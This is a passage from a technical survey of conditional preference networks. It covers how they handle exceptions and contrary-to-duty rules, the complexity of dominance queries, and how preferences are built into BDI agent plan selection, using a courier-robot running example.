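The third method records only what each exception changes. The meeting moves Q above D, and the low battery moves R above both D and Q. These changes are compatible and together give R, Q, D. The two full orderings conflicted because each repeated default priorities that its exception doesn't change. The meeting ordering repeated "D above R" and "Q above R", and the battery ordering repeated "D above Q". This method still fails if the changes themselves conflict, as they would if the designers insisted that quiet matters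 more than anything during a meeting, including the battery.

### An exception that reverses one pair

Recording only an exception's changes to the default can create a cycle. Suppose the default is D, Q, R, and an exception consists only of "R above D". Adding it to the default puts D above Q, Q above R, and R above D. Deleting "D above R" from the default doesn't remove the cycle, because that priority follows from "D above Q" and "Q above R".

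Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, begin with an example of exactly this form. (AGM is a standard theory of how to revise beliefs, named after its three authors.) Haret and Wallner require the result to include the new preference, so at least one of the default's two direct comparisons has to go. There are three possible repairs:

- Keep "D above Q", which gives R, D, Q.
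- Keep "Q above R", which gives Q, R, D.
- Drop both, which leaves R above D and Q unranked.

The choice of repair affects what the robot does. Suppose it can either deliver and return noisily (101) or stay quiet but neither deliver nor return (010). A strict ranking based on the first repair places 101 higher, while one based on the second places 010 higher.

Haret and Wallner solve this by ranking the default's own comparisons. Their procedure starts with the exception and every default comparison that isn't part of a cycle. It then goes through the remaining direct comparisons from most to least important. At each level of importance, it adds all the comparisons if this creates no cycle, and otherwise adds none. If "D above Q" matters more to the designers than "Q above R", the result is R, D, Q. If the two matter equally, the procedure drops both. A fourth goal at the bottom of the default,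 such as a clean floor, would stay there in every case because it isn't part of the cycle.

Haret and Wallner also proved that any method satisfying their conditions for reasonable revision behaves as if it followed such a ranking. Their work concerns lasting changes to preferences, but the same procedure can produce an ordering that applies only while a context holds.

Chomicki's *Database Querying under Changing Preferences* defines one revision as closer to the original than another if the comparisons it adds or removes are a proper subset of those the other adds or removes. None of the three repairs is closest by this test, so the designers cannot use it to pick the one that changes least. The first repair removes "D above R" and "Q above R" and adds their opposites. The second does the same with "D above R" and "D above Q". The third removes all three of the default's comparisons and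 adds "R above D". Each repair makes four changes, so no repair's changes are a proper subset of another's.

Chomicki's analysis shows which exceptions are safe. Suppose a program follows the exception for every pair the exception ranks, and the default for all other pairs. A default comparison that the exception reverses will return if it also follows from a chain of default comparisons that the exception doesn't reverse. "R above D" is therefore unsafe, because the chain from D to R through Q remains. The meeting exception is safe because nothing lies between D and Q in the default.

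The table compares the three methods for both cases.

| Method | Meeting and low battery | "R above D" |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | no answer without a further rule | R above D, Q unranked |
| Recording changes and repairing cycles | R, Q, D | three possible repairs |
| Keeping what is shared | no priorities between goals | no priorities, if the default counts as applicable |

Full replacement is the easiest method to check, because the designers have read every ordering the robot will use. It works best when they write complete orderings and there are few exceptions. If they had entered R, D, Q instead of "R above D", the program would not have had to resolve the question about Q. Recording changes is more useful when many contexts overlap, but the designers should inspect any repair that isn't unique. Keeping what is shared suits an agent that can ask for instructions when its ordering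 leaves a choice open.

### When the agent breaks a rule

Some conditions look like exceptions but need different treatment. One kind is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises because someone has broken another duty. In the town that Calegari and colleagues describe, dogs are forbidden, but a house with a dog must have a fence. The fence rule looks like a default of "no fence" with an exception for houses with dogs.

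Treating "has a dog" as a context causes a problem because a resident chooses whether to have a dog. The model would contain one ordering for houses with dogs and another for houses without, but no comparison between the two. It would support recommending a fence to anyone with a dog, but would give nobody a reason not to get a dog. The robot doesn't choose whether a meeting takes place, so putting quiet first during a meeting breaks no rule.

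A condition that the agent can bring about should therefore be a variable in the CP-net, with its own preference table. Calegari and colleagues proved that a CP-net can consistently combine a duty, a rule for when someone keeps it, and the opposite rule for when someone breaks it. They contrast this with standard deontic logic, which makes something obligatory only if it is true in every ideal world. In their example, no ideal world has a dog or a fence, so the logic can't require a fence for a house with a dog. Dividing worlds into ideal and non-ideal is too coarse, since a world with a dog is non-ideal with or without a fence. A CP-net can have as many levels as the rules need. The town also requires any fence to be white, which adds a third variable whose parent is the fence.

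Boutilier discusses a case with the same structure as the courier's D and R. Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother. If she buys it, she ought to call to say she is coming, and if she doesn't, she ought not to call. Buying the ticket corresponds to delivering the parcel, and calling to returning to the charger. In Boutilier's logic, buying the ticket and calling is best, but if she doesn't buy it, not calling is better than calling.

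The logic leaves open whether buying the ticket without calling is better than doing neither, and System Z ranks them equally. The corresponding CP-net ranks buying the ticket without calling higher, because a parent outranks its child. The courier's equivalent choice is between delivering without returning and doing neither. Designers who want a robot to keep its main duty even when it will fail at a dependent one need to use the CP-net's stronger statement or add that comparison themselves.

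## Comparing two outcomes and choosing one

Designers can ask two questions about a pair of outcomes, A and B. In a dominance query, they ask whether A is better than B in every ordering that fits the tables. In an ordering query, they ask only whether at least one such ordering puts A above B, which is true unless the tables make B better.

The courier's tables rank a quiet delivery with the robot still out (110) above a noisy failure with the robot out (000), as the chain 000 → 010 → 110 proves. No chain leads from 110 to 000, and none connects the noisy delivery (101) and the quiet failure (010) in either direction.

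| Question | 110 and 000 | 101 and 010 |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance: is the first better? | yes | no |
| Dominance: is the second better? | no | no |
| Ordering: can the first go above the second? | yes | yes |
| Ordering: can the second go above the first? | no | yes |

Both ordering queries about 101 and 010 return "yes" because sorting by delivery first puts 101 above 010, while sorting by quiet first puts 010 above 101. A program that treated "yes" as "better" would rank each outcome above the other.

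The right type of query depends on the task. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a seller who wants to list products so that no customer sees an item before a better one. Ordering queries are enough for that. A robot that should abandon a plan only for a better one needs dominance queries.

### A quick test for ordering queries

The tables make 010 better than 101 exactly when no ordering consistent with them ranks 101 above 010. An exact answer to an ordering query thus also answers a dominance query, and the two are equally hard in general. But for any two outcomes, at least one of the two ordering queries has the answer "yes", and if the net has no cycles, a program can find such a query in time proportional to the number of variables.

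The program looks for variables that differ between the two outcomes although all their ancestors (parents, parents' parents and so on) have the same values in both. If such a variable has its better value in the first outcome, the first outcome can rank above the second, as it does when outcomes are sorted by the ancestors, then by this variable, then by the rest. If another such variable has its better value in the second outcome, the two outcomes are incomparable.

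Outcome 101 has the preferred value of D, and 010 has the preferred value of Q. The program ignores R because its parent, D, also differs. This test gives the right answer for all 28 of the courier's pairs, but it can miss an incomparable pair when the graph has longer paths. In the dinner example, the soup depends on the main course and the wine depends on the soup. The two unranked dinners differ in their main course and wine, but the test considers only the main course. It therefore finds that the meat dinner can be ranked above the fish dinner, but misses that the reverse is also possible.

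Boutilier and colleagues proved that the test can still be used to sort a list of outcomes. A program can run it on every pair and, whenever the test finds that only one of the two can go on top, put that one first. These decisions never form a cycle, and the finished list never places an outcome below one that it beats. With 100 options and 20 variables, there are 4,950 pairs, so the program compares at most about 99,000 pairs of values.

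### How long a chain can get

A chain of flips may have to change a variable that has the same value at both ends. Suppose A is always better at 1, B should match A, and C should be the opposite of B. Written in the order A, B, C, the outcomes 010 and 111 differ only in A and C. But C can change to 1 only while B is 0, so the shortest chain flips B twice:

010 → 000 → 001 → 101 → 111.

When every variable has at most one parent, Boutilier and colleagues' procedure finds such a chain without backtracking. It sets aside any variable at the bottom of the graph that already has its target value. It then flips the lowest remaining variable that can improve, and repeats both steps. Here it flips B and then C, sets C aside, and flips A and then B.

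Boutilier and colleagues extended this example to a line of 2k + 1 variables that requires (k + 1)² flips, or 121 for 21 variables. Chains can't get much longer than that in such graphs. After a yes/no variable flips, it has the value its table ranks higher, so it can't flip again until at least one of its parents does. A variable without parents therefore flips at most once, its child at most twice, and its grandchild at most three times.

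With several parents, these limits add up. If every variable is a parent of all the later ones, the limits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These are only upper limits, but Boutilier and colleagues cite a proof that some nets without cycles need exponentially long chains when the number of parents is unlimited, so a chain of flips is not always a short proof that one outcome is better.

### How hard dominance queries are

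The difficulty of a dominance query depends on the shape of the dependency graph. These results are for yes/no variables:

| Dependency graph | Difficulty of a dominance query |
|---|---|
| Every variable has at most one parent, and there are no cycles | quadratic time |
| No loops, even if one ignores the directions of the arrows | polynomial time, if the number of parents has a fixed limit |
| No cycles, and at most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete |
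| No cycles | NP-hard |
| Any graph | PSPACE-complete |

The courier's net belongs in the first row. Boutilier and colleagues established the first four results, and Goldsmith and colleagues established the last. For the first row, *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* cites a later method that runs in linear time. Since the chain can be quadratically long, this method must reach its answer without writing out the whole chain.

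A program can quickly check a solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Boutilier and colleagues proved the third result by translating a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a dominance query. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "p or not-q or r". In the net, each letter has two switches, one for "true" and one for "false", and each switch is always better on than off. Each condition has a variable that is better on only if at least one of the condition's terms has its matching switch on and the opposite switch off.

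The query is whether having everything on is better than having everything off. Each letter has two switches. Because a chain can turn a switch on but never off again, the first of the two to go on fixes the letter's value. Once the second is on, the letter no longer helps meet any condition. A chain from "everything off" to "everything on" therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

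Each condition in this proof has six parents. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018) showed that three are enough to make the problem NP-hard. At that time, nobody knew whether dominance queries for all yes/no nets without cycles were in NP or harder. *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) proved that deciding whether two outcomes are incomparable is also NP-hard for nets without cycles.

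For general nets, Goldsmith and colleagues translated planning problems into dominance queries. Each action becomes one or more improving flips, and a plan becomes a chain of flips. Their hardness result holds even for consistent nets, but it depends on writing the net with logical conditions instead of full tables. Half the variables in their construction depend on all the others, so full tables for those variables would be exponentially large. They left open whether the problem stays as hard when each variable has a limited number of parents.

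### Making the search faster

A program can often avoid most of the search. One of Boutilier and colleagues' methods first checks whether each variable can change in the way the query requires. For 101 to be better than 010, a chain would have to turn quiet into noise. No row of the courier's tables allows that, so the program can answer "no" without searching. Another method lists the variables with parents before children. Once the variables at the end of the list all have their target values, the search doesn't need to change them again, because no earlier variable depends on them.

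Laing developed two further methods. One uses numbers to cut off parts of the search. For example, suppose each of the courier's outcomes gets 2 points for a delivery, 1 for quiet, and 1 if the robot is in the right place. Every improving flip raises the score, so the search can abandon any outcome that scores at least as much as the target without being the target. The only improving flip from 010, which has 2 points, leads to 110, which has 3. The target, 101, also has 3, so the search stops.

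Laing's other method simplifies the net before the search starts. It removes variables that can't affect the answer and splits the net into unconnected parts that can be searched separately. For the courier, that means one search for Q and another for D and R. In Laing's experiments, both methods made dominance queries significantly faster and outperformed earlier techniques. They can be combined with each other and with those techniques.

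In *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences*, Ahmed and Mouhoub (2021) divide the query instead. They go through the variables, again with parents before children, until they find one on which the two outcomes differ, then solve a smaller problem for each of its two values. In the worst case, their method still has to search a large part of the space.

A program can also use an approximation. In *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences*, Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues (2003) replace the net's ordering with one that keeps all its comparisons, adds others, and lets a program compare two outcomes in linear time. The courier's points also preserve all 22 comparisons, but they rank three of the six open pairs and tie the other three. The noisy delivery, for example, scores higher than the quiet failure. That does no harm when a program only needs a sensible order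 for a list, but the higher score isn't evidence that the designers prefer the noisy delivery.

### When some outcomes are unavailable

If every outcome is available, an outcome is undominated exactly when no single flip improves it. A program can check this quickly, even in a net with cycles. The shortcut can fail when some outcomes are unavailable. Suppose the courier has two routes. One leads to 111, and the other leads to 100, because it is noisy and leaves the robot too far from its charger to return. The first result is better, but every chain that proves it passes through an outcome that neither route can produce:

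- 100 → 110 → 111
- 100 → 101 → 111

A program that tries each single flip of 100 will find only two improvements, 110 and 101, discard both as unavailable, and wrongly accept 100 as undominated. It never wrongly rejects an option, because an option is dominated if a single improving flip leads to another available option. The test is therefore a safe first filter, as long as a dominance query then checks the remaining options.

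Goldsmith and colleagues mention two definitions of "better" for such cases. If chains may pass through unavailable outcomes, checking that an option is undominated is PSPACE-complete for general nets, even with only two options. If chains must stay within the available outcomes, it is enough to check single flips, but 111 and 100 both count as undominated. The first definition suits the courier better, because the designers' opinion of 100 doesn't depend on which routes exist.

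If the net has no cycles, a program can find one undominated option without any dominance queries. It goes through the variables with parents before children, tries the best value of each first, and backs up whenever a restriction rules out a combination. Suppose the robot can't both deliver the parcel and stay quiet. Starting with D, the program chooses "delivered", finds that "quiet" is impossible, and continues with "noisy" and "at charger", which gives 101. The search in effect reads down an ordering that fits the tables and stops at the first available outcome, so no available outcome can be better. The only part that can be hard is satisfying the restrictions, if there are many.

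Finding all the undominated options takes more work. Ahmed and Mouhoub explain that the usual algorithms use dominance queries to compare each new candidate with the ones they have already found. For the courier, the complete set is 101 and 010.

### Choosing among undominated options

The tables give the robot no reason to prefer 101 to 010 or the reverse, so it needs another rule.

The agent could ask someone, if a person is available, has a view and can answer in time. Boutilier and colleagues warn that too many questions annoy people, so it helps to ask questions that settle several pairs at once. If the designers say only that they prefer 101 to 010, their answer settles two of the six open pairs, because 010 is already known to be better than 011. If they say that delivery has priority over quiet, their answer settles four.

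The robot could also keep to its current course unless another option is better. This assumes that the current course is still possible and harmless to continue. The choice also depends on history, so a robot that has started a noisy delivery will finish it, while an identical robot that is waiting quietly will keep waiting. The rule needs dominance queries, because a "yes" to an ordering query doesn't show that the other option is better. If a query takes too long, the robot can carry on. The rule also prevents the robot from switching between incomparable options until it ends up with something worse, a danger discussed in a later section.

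The easiest rule is to pick any undominated option. Domshlak and colleagues suggest something similar for software that advises people, where the program can offer a user one undominated option without asking for more preferences. Using the rule in a robot that acts on its own means assuming that its designers would accept either result. That is reasonable if they have no preference between the two, but not if they have one that they forgot to state.

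An arbitrary choice can also hide a priority. In the search described above, starting with D always gives 101, while starting with Q always gives 010. A programmer who happened to list D first has in effect decided that delivery matters more than quiet. Choosing at random would avoid this bias but make the robot harder to predict.

Finally, the designers could add the priority D ▷ Q, which selects 101. It also applies to every other choice in which delivery conflicts with quiet, so the designers must be willing to make the same judgement in cases they haven't considered. Ahmed and Mouhoub propose a systematic version, which finds the pairs of variables that the net doesn't already rank by importance and asks the user about each one. For the courier, it would ask about D and Q and about Q and R, but not about D and R, because a parent already outranks its child.

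Ahmed and Mouhoub say that the answers produce a complete ordering, so there is always a single best available option, which a program can find without dominance queries. This is true for the courier, but pairwise priorities don't always produce a complete ordering. With three independent goals, they can leave 100 and 011 unranked. A strict ranking guarantees a complete ordering and also makes any two outcomes easy to compare.

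## Putting the ordering into an agent program

An agent program usually chooses between plans, so its designers have to connect their ordering of outcomes to the plans that might produce them. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, a common type based on a philosophical theory of how people act on their plans.

### How a BDI agent chooses a plan

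A BDI agent has beliefs about its surroundings, goals it could pursue (its desires) and plans it has committed to (its intentions). AgentSpeak is a widely used language for such agents. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) explains that a plan in AgentSpeak consists of a goal, the conditions under which the agent may use the plan, and a sequence of steps. An event, such as the arrival of a parcel, gives the agent a goal. The agent finds the plans for that goal, discards those whose conditions don't fit its beliefs, and starts one of the rest. Some steps are actions and others are subgoals. The agent treats a subgoal as a new event and chooses a plan for it in the same way, but only when it reaches that step.

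The courier's designers might write two plans for the goal "handle the parcel":

```
handle the parcel, if the office is open:  deliver; return to charger
handle the parcel:                         wait quietly in the corridor
```

Suppose the robot rattles whenever it carries a parcel. The upper plan then leads to 101 (a noisy delivery and return) and the lower one to 010 (a quiet failure away from the charger). The courier's tables don't rank these outcomes.

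BDI platforms normally use the first applicable plan in the script. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) defines this ordered choice as selecting a plan only if its condition is true and the conditions of all earlier plans are false. The robot will therefore deliver whenever the office is open. By writing the plans in this order, the programmer has given delivery priority over quiet, perhaps without meaning to.

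*Integrating CP-Nets in Reactive BDI Agents* (Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2019) objects that such scripts leave the preferences implicit, which makes the agent's choices hard to trace and the plans hard to reuse for someone with other preferences. Programmers can replace the function that selects a plan, but *An Agent-based Approach to the Governance of Complex Cyber-Infrastructures* (Mohajeri Parizi, 2024) points out that this moves part of the decision out of the script, which makes the program less transparent.

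Three designs make the preferences explicit. The 2019 method uses a CP-net to sort the plans before the agent runs. A 2022 design by the same three researchers, Mohajeriparizi and colleagues, uses preferences while the agent runs to fill in goals whose details are still open. Another group's design uses a preference language called LPP to score plans by the properties of their results.

| | Compiled CP-net | Run-time goal refinement | LPP scores |
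|---|---|---|---|
| What people order | goals to adopt or avoid | ways of filling in a goal's details | properties of results, such as the type of hotel |
| When the program uses the ordering | once, before the agent runs | whenever a goal has open details | whenever a goal has several plans |
| What the programmer supplies | plans and a CP-net | plans and preference statements, which can depend on beliefs | plans, with the properties and costs of each |
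| Options that the preferences don't rank | the method assumes there are none | the agent takes the first | every plan gets a score, so the only open cases are equal scores |

### Compiling a CP-net into the order of the plans

In the 2019 method, every goal in the script becomes a variable with two values, "adopt" and "avoid". The designers write a CP-net over these variables, and a program uses it to sort the plans for each goal from best to worst. The agent can then run the sorted script without further reasoning about preferences, which helps in simulations with many agents.

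Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues' example is a holiday assistant:

| Goal | Plans |
|---|---|
| travelling | fly (subgoal: reserving), or drive (check the car) |
| accommodating | book a hotel (subgoal: reserving) |
| reserving | pay online (subgoal: paying online), or pay cash (check the wallet) |
| paying online | authorise the payment |

A preference can depend on a choice that the agent hasn't made yet. Suppose a user wants the agent to arrange travel only if it pays online. The agent adopts the goal of travelling before it chooses how to pay, so checking its current goals won't reveal whether the condition holds. The program therefore works out in advance what each plan could lead to:

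1. It finds the subgoals of each plan. A subgoal is certain if the agent adopts it however it carries out the plan, and possible if the agent adopts it only in some cases. For flying, reserving is certain and paying online is possible.
2. It lists the plan's motivational contexts, which are the combinations of higher goals that the agent might be pursuing when it reaches the plan. Reserving can serve travelling or accommodating, or neither if the request comes from outside.
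3. It writes down an outcome for each plan in each motivational context. The plan's own goal and its certain subgoals count as adopted, the higher goals have the values given by the context, and the possible subgoals stay open. All other goals count as avoided.
4. It completes the outcome optimistically, using the forward sweep to give each open subgoal its best possible value.
5. It compares the completed outcomes and rewrites the script with the better plan first. If the order depends on the motivational context, it writes a separate list of plans for each.

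A motivational context is not a context like "a meeting is in progress", because it consists of goals that the agent has adopted.

Step 4 is optimistic because the agent makes the later choices itself and can be expected to make good ones. A pessimistic method would judge a plan by what happens no matter how the agent carries it out. Even when the agent chooses well, circumstances can interfere, for example if the payment website is down.

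Step 1 needs a correction to work for the courier. Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues draw a graph of the goals and plans, and count a subgoal as certain if every path from the plan down to a plan without subgoals passes through it. This works in the holiday example, where no plan has more than one subgoal. The courier's upper plan has two, "deliver" and "return to charger". Each path passes through only one of them, so neither is on every path, although the agent adopts both. The program would treat both as merely possible, and step 4 might then proceed as if the agent avoids a subgoal that the plan always includes. A better rule counts every subgoal listed in the plan as certain, along with anything that is certain in all the plans for that subgoal.

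### Checking the travel example

The holiday assistant's user has seven preferences, all else being equal:

- Not travelling is better than travelling.
- When travelling, not reserving is better than reserving. When not travelling, reserving is better.
- When travelling, paying online is better than not paying online. When not travelling, it is worse.
- Accommodating is better than not accommodating if the agent reserves something, and worse if it doesn't.

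Travelling is therefore the parent of both reserving and paying online, and reserving is the parent of accommodating. After the optimistic completion, the two travel plans have these outcomes:

| Goal | Flying | Driving | Better value when travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| travelling | adopted | adopted | (the same in both) |
| reserving | adopted | avoided | avoided |
| paying online | adopted | avoided | adopted |
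| accommodating | avoided | avoided | (the same in both) |

Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues conclude that driving is better than flying, and their compiled script always tries driving first. But that conclusion doesn't seem to follow from the user's statements, since driving has the better value for reserving, flying has the better value for paying online, and neither variable is the other's parent.

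A chain of improving flips from flying to driving would have to include giving up paying online, which is an improvement only when the user isn't travelling. Travelling could be dropped first, but it could never be added back, because not travelling is always better. A chain from driving to flying would have to include adding reserving while the user is travelling, which is never an improvement. No chain leads in either direction, so the two outcomes are incomparable.

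The quick test from Boutilier and colleagues shows that the user's statements allow either plan to be ranked above the other. The compiled script follows one of these orderings, but the user might prefer the plans in the opposite order.

The missing statement is a priority of reserving over paying online. Since the two outcomes differ only in those variables, the priority ranks driving above flying. It creates no cycle with the arrows in the net, so the statements remain consistent. Without the priority, the optimistic completion leaves the two outcomes unranked. If the agent had to pay for the flight in cash, driving would be better even without the priority, because a single flip of reserving would lead from flying to driving.

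For the goal of reserving, the compiled order does follow from the statements. The two plans differ only in whether the agent pays online, so a single flip is enough to order them in each case. The script tries online payment first if the agent is travelling and not accommodating, and cash first if the agent is not travelling.

The method leaves out the case where the agent is pursuing both goals, because neither leads to the other in the graph. But someone planning a holiday may well want transport and a hotel at once. If the program checks all of the agent's current goals and finds both, none of the compiled conditions will hold, and the agent will have no plan for reserving anything.

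Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues assume that the CP-net puts the plans in a total order. They leave resolving conflicts in a partial order, perhaps with the user's help, to later work. They report no measurements and leave the method's complexity open. The number of motivational contexts probably adds to the computation, since a plan with k possible higher goals could have up to 2ᵏ of them, although the structure of the goals rules some out.

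A default ordering with exceptions fits this method well if the program sorts the plans once for each ordering and adds the context as a condition. With the meeting exception, the courier's script would become:

```
if a meeting is in progress:  wait quietly; otherwise deliver and return
if not:                       deliver and return; otherwise wait quietly
```

Here "otherwise" means "if the plan before it isn't applicable". Since waiting quietly is always possible, the robot will never deliver during a meeting. The designers can see this in the script. But if their preferences change, they have to compile the script again.

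### Filling in a goal at run time

The 2022 method of Mohajeriparizi and colleagues ranks the ways of filling in a goal's open details. A BDI agent can adopt an abstract goal, such as "order a meal", without having decided which meal. The plans may be the same for every meal, so sorting them wouldn't help the agent choose one.

Each preference statement has the form "G is better than G′ if C". The agent checks condition C against its beliefs, and the statement is active only while C holds. In the main example, an agent chooses a restaurant and a three-course meal. Meat is the better main course in an Italian restaurant, and fish is better in a French one. As in the earlier dinner example, fish soup goes with meat and vegetable soup with fish. White wine again goes with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, but here the matching wine is better than any other drink, not just the other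 wine.

With this format, the designers don't need to know every drink on the menu, as the statements about wine show. A condition can also contain arithmetic, so one statement can make any cheaper restaurant better than a more expensive one.

Under another statement, the agent prefers its current restaurant to any other, regardless of the meal. The agent fills in the restaurant's name from its beliefs, so the preference changes whenever the agent moves. An agent in the French restaurant stays there and orders vegetable soup, fish and red wine.

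Suppose the agent is at home and receives a request for a meal with meat. The preference for staying where it is is now inactive, and another statement ranks the Italian restaurant with meat above any other restaurant, so the agent goes there. Its new location activates the preference for meat at the Italian restaurant, but the request has already settled that choice. The agent orders fish soup, meat and white wine.

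In an ordinary CP-net, these preferences would form a cycle, because the choices of restaurant and main course depend on each other. The agent avoids the cycle by making the choices at different times. The statements about Italian and French main courses aren't active at home, and by the time they become active, the agent has chosen a restaurant.

The courier's default and exception can use the same format:

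```
deliver is better than keep quiet, if no meeting is in progress
keep quiet is better than deliver, if a meeting is in progress
```

The condition on the default does the work of the "otherwise" row in a TCP-net.

When every option is dominated, the agent falls back on the first applicable one. This keeps the program running but can hide a mistake. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the restaurant agent believe it is in both restaurants. Every meal with meat is then worse than the same meal with fish, and vice versa, so the agent orders the first meal on its list, which is vegetable soup, fish and white wine. The contradiction concerned only the main course, but the fallback also ignores the preference for red wine with vegetable soup. Designers should at least have the program record each use of the fallback.

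### Testing statements one at a time

The agent finds the best options with a short rule in Prolog, a programming language in which programs answer queries by searching through facts and rules. An option passes if the program cannot prove that any other option is better. Mohajeriparizi and colleagues define one option as better than another if it ranks higher in every ordering that satisfies the active statements, which includes comparisons that follow from a chain of statements. But their Prolog code has no rule for transitivity, so it looks only for a single statement that ranks one option above the other.

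This makes no difference for the eight meals, because every step of every chain is an available meal. If some options are missing, the program can make the single-flip error described earlier. For example, a courier that can achieve only 111 or 100 may choose 100.

The obvious rule for adding transitivity ("A is better than C if A is better than B and B is better than C") can call itself forever in standard Prolog. The designers would need a search that records which outcomes it has visited and can pass through unavailable ones, so they would again have to answer dominance queries.

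The rule needs at most about n·m² tests for n statements and m options, or 384 tests for six statements about eight meals. This count is polynomial in the number of options, but the number of options can double with each open yes/no detail. The forward sweep would avoid comparing all these options, but Mohajeriparizi and colleagues couldn't use it because their statements change with the agent's beliefs and don't identify parents explicitly.

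Mohajeriparizi and colleagues describe the computational complexity as the same as for CP-nets, citing Boutilier and colleagues' result on ordering queries. But that result is stated in terms of the number of variables, not the number of statements, and it doesn't cover both ordering queries about a pair of outcomes. Mohajeriparizi and colleagues have published a working prototype but give no running times.

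### Scoring the properties of results

In the design based on LPP, people state preferences about properties such as the type of accommodation or the method of payment. The programmer attaches these properties to the plans that produce them, usually the most detailed plans, and enters what each plan costs. As Mohajeri Parizi explains, the program then passes this information up the tree of goals and plans before the agent runs. So when the agent chooses between a hostel and a hotel, it can take into account that only the hotel plan could lead to a five-star room.

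Users don't need to know anything about the plans, and people with different preferences can use the same program. But the programmer has to describe each plan's results, which the 2022 method doesn't require.

LPP describes preferences in logical terms, but this design turns them into numbers. Each plan gets a score from 0 to 100 on each preference, where lower is better. The agent adds up each plan's scores and tries the plan with the lowest total first, then the next lowest if that fails. The totals make every pair of plans comparable, but adding scores introduces trade-offs between preferences that the user may not have intended.

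In one example, a backpacker prefers the train to the plane but also wants to spend as little as possible. The plane costs at least 110 and the train at least 115. Each plan satisfies one preference and gets 100 points for failing the other, so the totals are equal and the agent may choose either. A price difference of 5 cancels the preference for the train, and a difference of 500 would do the same, because the rule for saving money gives 0 points to the cheapest plan and 100 to all the others.

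The program can also choose the order of subgoals. If a user wants a hotel only when the flight isn't with a certain airline, the agent should book the flight before the accommodation. The program finds such cases by checking which goals appear in the conditions of the user's preferences, and it schedules those goals first where it can. When preferences imply opposite orders, the program uses the one implied by more of them.

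The developers tested their program on a holiday example with 200 possible outcomes, with and without plans that failed. They judged the extra computing time negligible, so they did not formally measure it. They also did not test whether people were more satisfied with the results.

### Adopting a goal and achieving it

The variables in the 2019 method describe what the agent sets out to do, whereas the courier's variables D, Q and R describe what happens. These can differ whenever an action fails.

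Suppose the designers copy the courier's net into the 2019 method, so that returning to the charger is better if the robot has adopted the goal of delivering. The robot sets out noisily with the parcel and finds the office locked. It still has a reason to return, because it adopted the goal of delivering. Judged by its adopted goals, it has both delivered and returned, but it has actually made noise, failed to deliver and returned to its charger. This is outcome 001, the worst of the eight.

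A goal can also be met without the agent adopting it, as when a colleague picks up the parcel or the corridor is quiet because everyone has gone home. A CP-net over adopted goals would treat such goals as unmet.

Some preferences are about adopting a goal rather than achieving it. Someone who would rather not pay online may object to entering their card details, whether or not the payment succeeds. Designers should therefore ask whether the preference over each variable is about the attempt or the result.

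*Declarative Preferences in Reactive BDI Agents*, a later paper by Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers, replaces adopted goals with states of the world. The programmer also has to list the expected effects of every basic action. A program uses these effects to simulate all the ways the script could run, finds the best result of each plan in each situation, and sorts the plans as before.

The example is a player who can play for fun, play to win, or play safely to avoid losing. Even this small script produces 192 possible runs. Of these, 36 involve the choice between the three plans, and they give six different outcomes for each plan. The three researchers report no running times and acknowledge that exploring every situation and outcome is intractable in general.

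As in the travel example, the published order seems to need an extra priority. For a player at the top of the ranking, it places playing for fun above playing to win. Playing for fun brings enjoyment and the spectators' support but no victory, while playing to win brings victory without either. None of the printed statements ranks not winning above winning, so no chain of improving flips can lead from winning to not winning.

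This later method still depends on the programmer's expectations, for example that an agent will have a train ticket after buying one. It also ranks each plan by its best expected result, so a plan does not rank lower because it rarely works.

The other two designs can respond to what happens. LPP preferences can depend on whether a goal has succeeded or failed, so the courier's designers could make it prefer returning after a successful delivery and staying out after a failed one. With the 2022 method, they could make the same preference depend on whether the robot believes the parcel has arrived. The robot would then stay out after finding the office locked, provided it updates that belief from evidence of the delivery and not just because it has reached the end of its delivery plan.

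## Eliciting the statements and revising them

So far the courier's designers have known what to write in each table. In practice they have to work this out themselves or ask the people the robot serves, and some of the answers will be wrong or will change later.

### Asking directly

The simplest method follows the structure of the net. For each variable, the designers ask which other variables can change the preference over its values, then fill in the rows of its preference table. A net with n variables has n(n − 1) possible arrows, so the courier's net needs 6 questions about arrows and 4 about rows. A net with ten variables, each with at most two parents, needs 90 questions about arrows and up to 40 about rows.

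Questions about rows suit the way people talk because, as Laing notes, people usually state their preferences assuming all else is equal. Questions about arrows are harder because answering them means thinking through every circumstance at once. Suppose the designers picture the end of the day, when the parcels have gone, and say that the robot should be at its charger. They miss the arrow from D to R and write one row instead of two. When the office is locked, the forward sweep then gives 011 instead of 010, and the robot parks with the parcel still on board.

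Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, point out that a program usually doesn't know the arrows in advance, and that most variables may not matter. For example, a recommender system can describe its products with thousands of variables, only a few of which affect a customer's preferences. They also cite consumer research which found that people can meaningfully compare two options only if the options differ in very few respects. Their program therefore asks about pairs that differ in a single variable.

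### Learning from comparisons

The program can ask the person two kinds of question. In a comparison (a "membership query" in the literature), it asks whether one outcome is better than another. In a proposal (an "equivalence query"), it presents a whole net, and the person either accepts it or names a pair of outcomes that the net orders wrongly.

Koriche and Zanuttini proved that, with proposals alone, the number needed can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of variables, even for nets without cycles. Suppose someone prefers one value of a variable only when ten particular variables, out of 1,023 others, are all true. There are more than 10²³ possible sets of ten. For any reasonably small net the program proposes, the person can give a correcting example that rules out only a tiny share of these sets.

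Adding comparisons solves the problem. If the variables are yes/no and the arrows form no cycles, the program needs at most s + 1 proposals and e⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons, where n is the number of variables, e is the number of arrows, and s is the number of rows and arrows together. The courier has three variables, four rows and one arrow, so 6 proposals and 2 comparisons are enough. If those three variables were among 1,000, the program would still need at most 6 proposals, and at most 10 comparisons.

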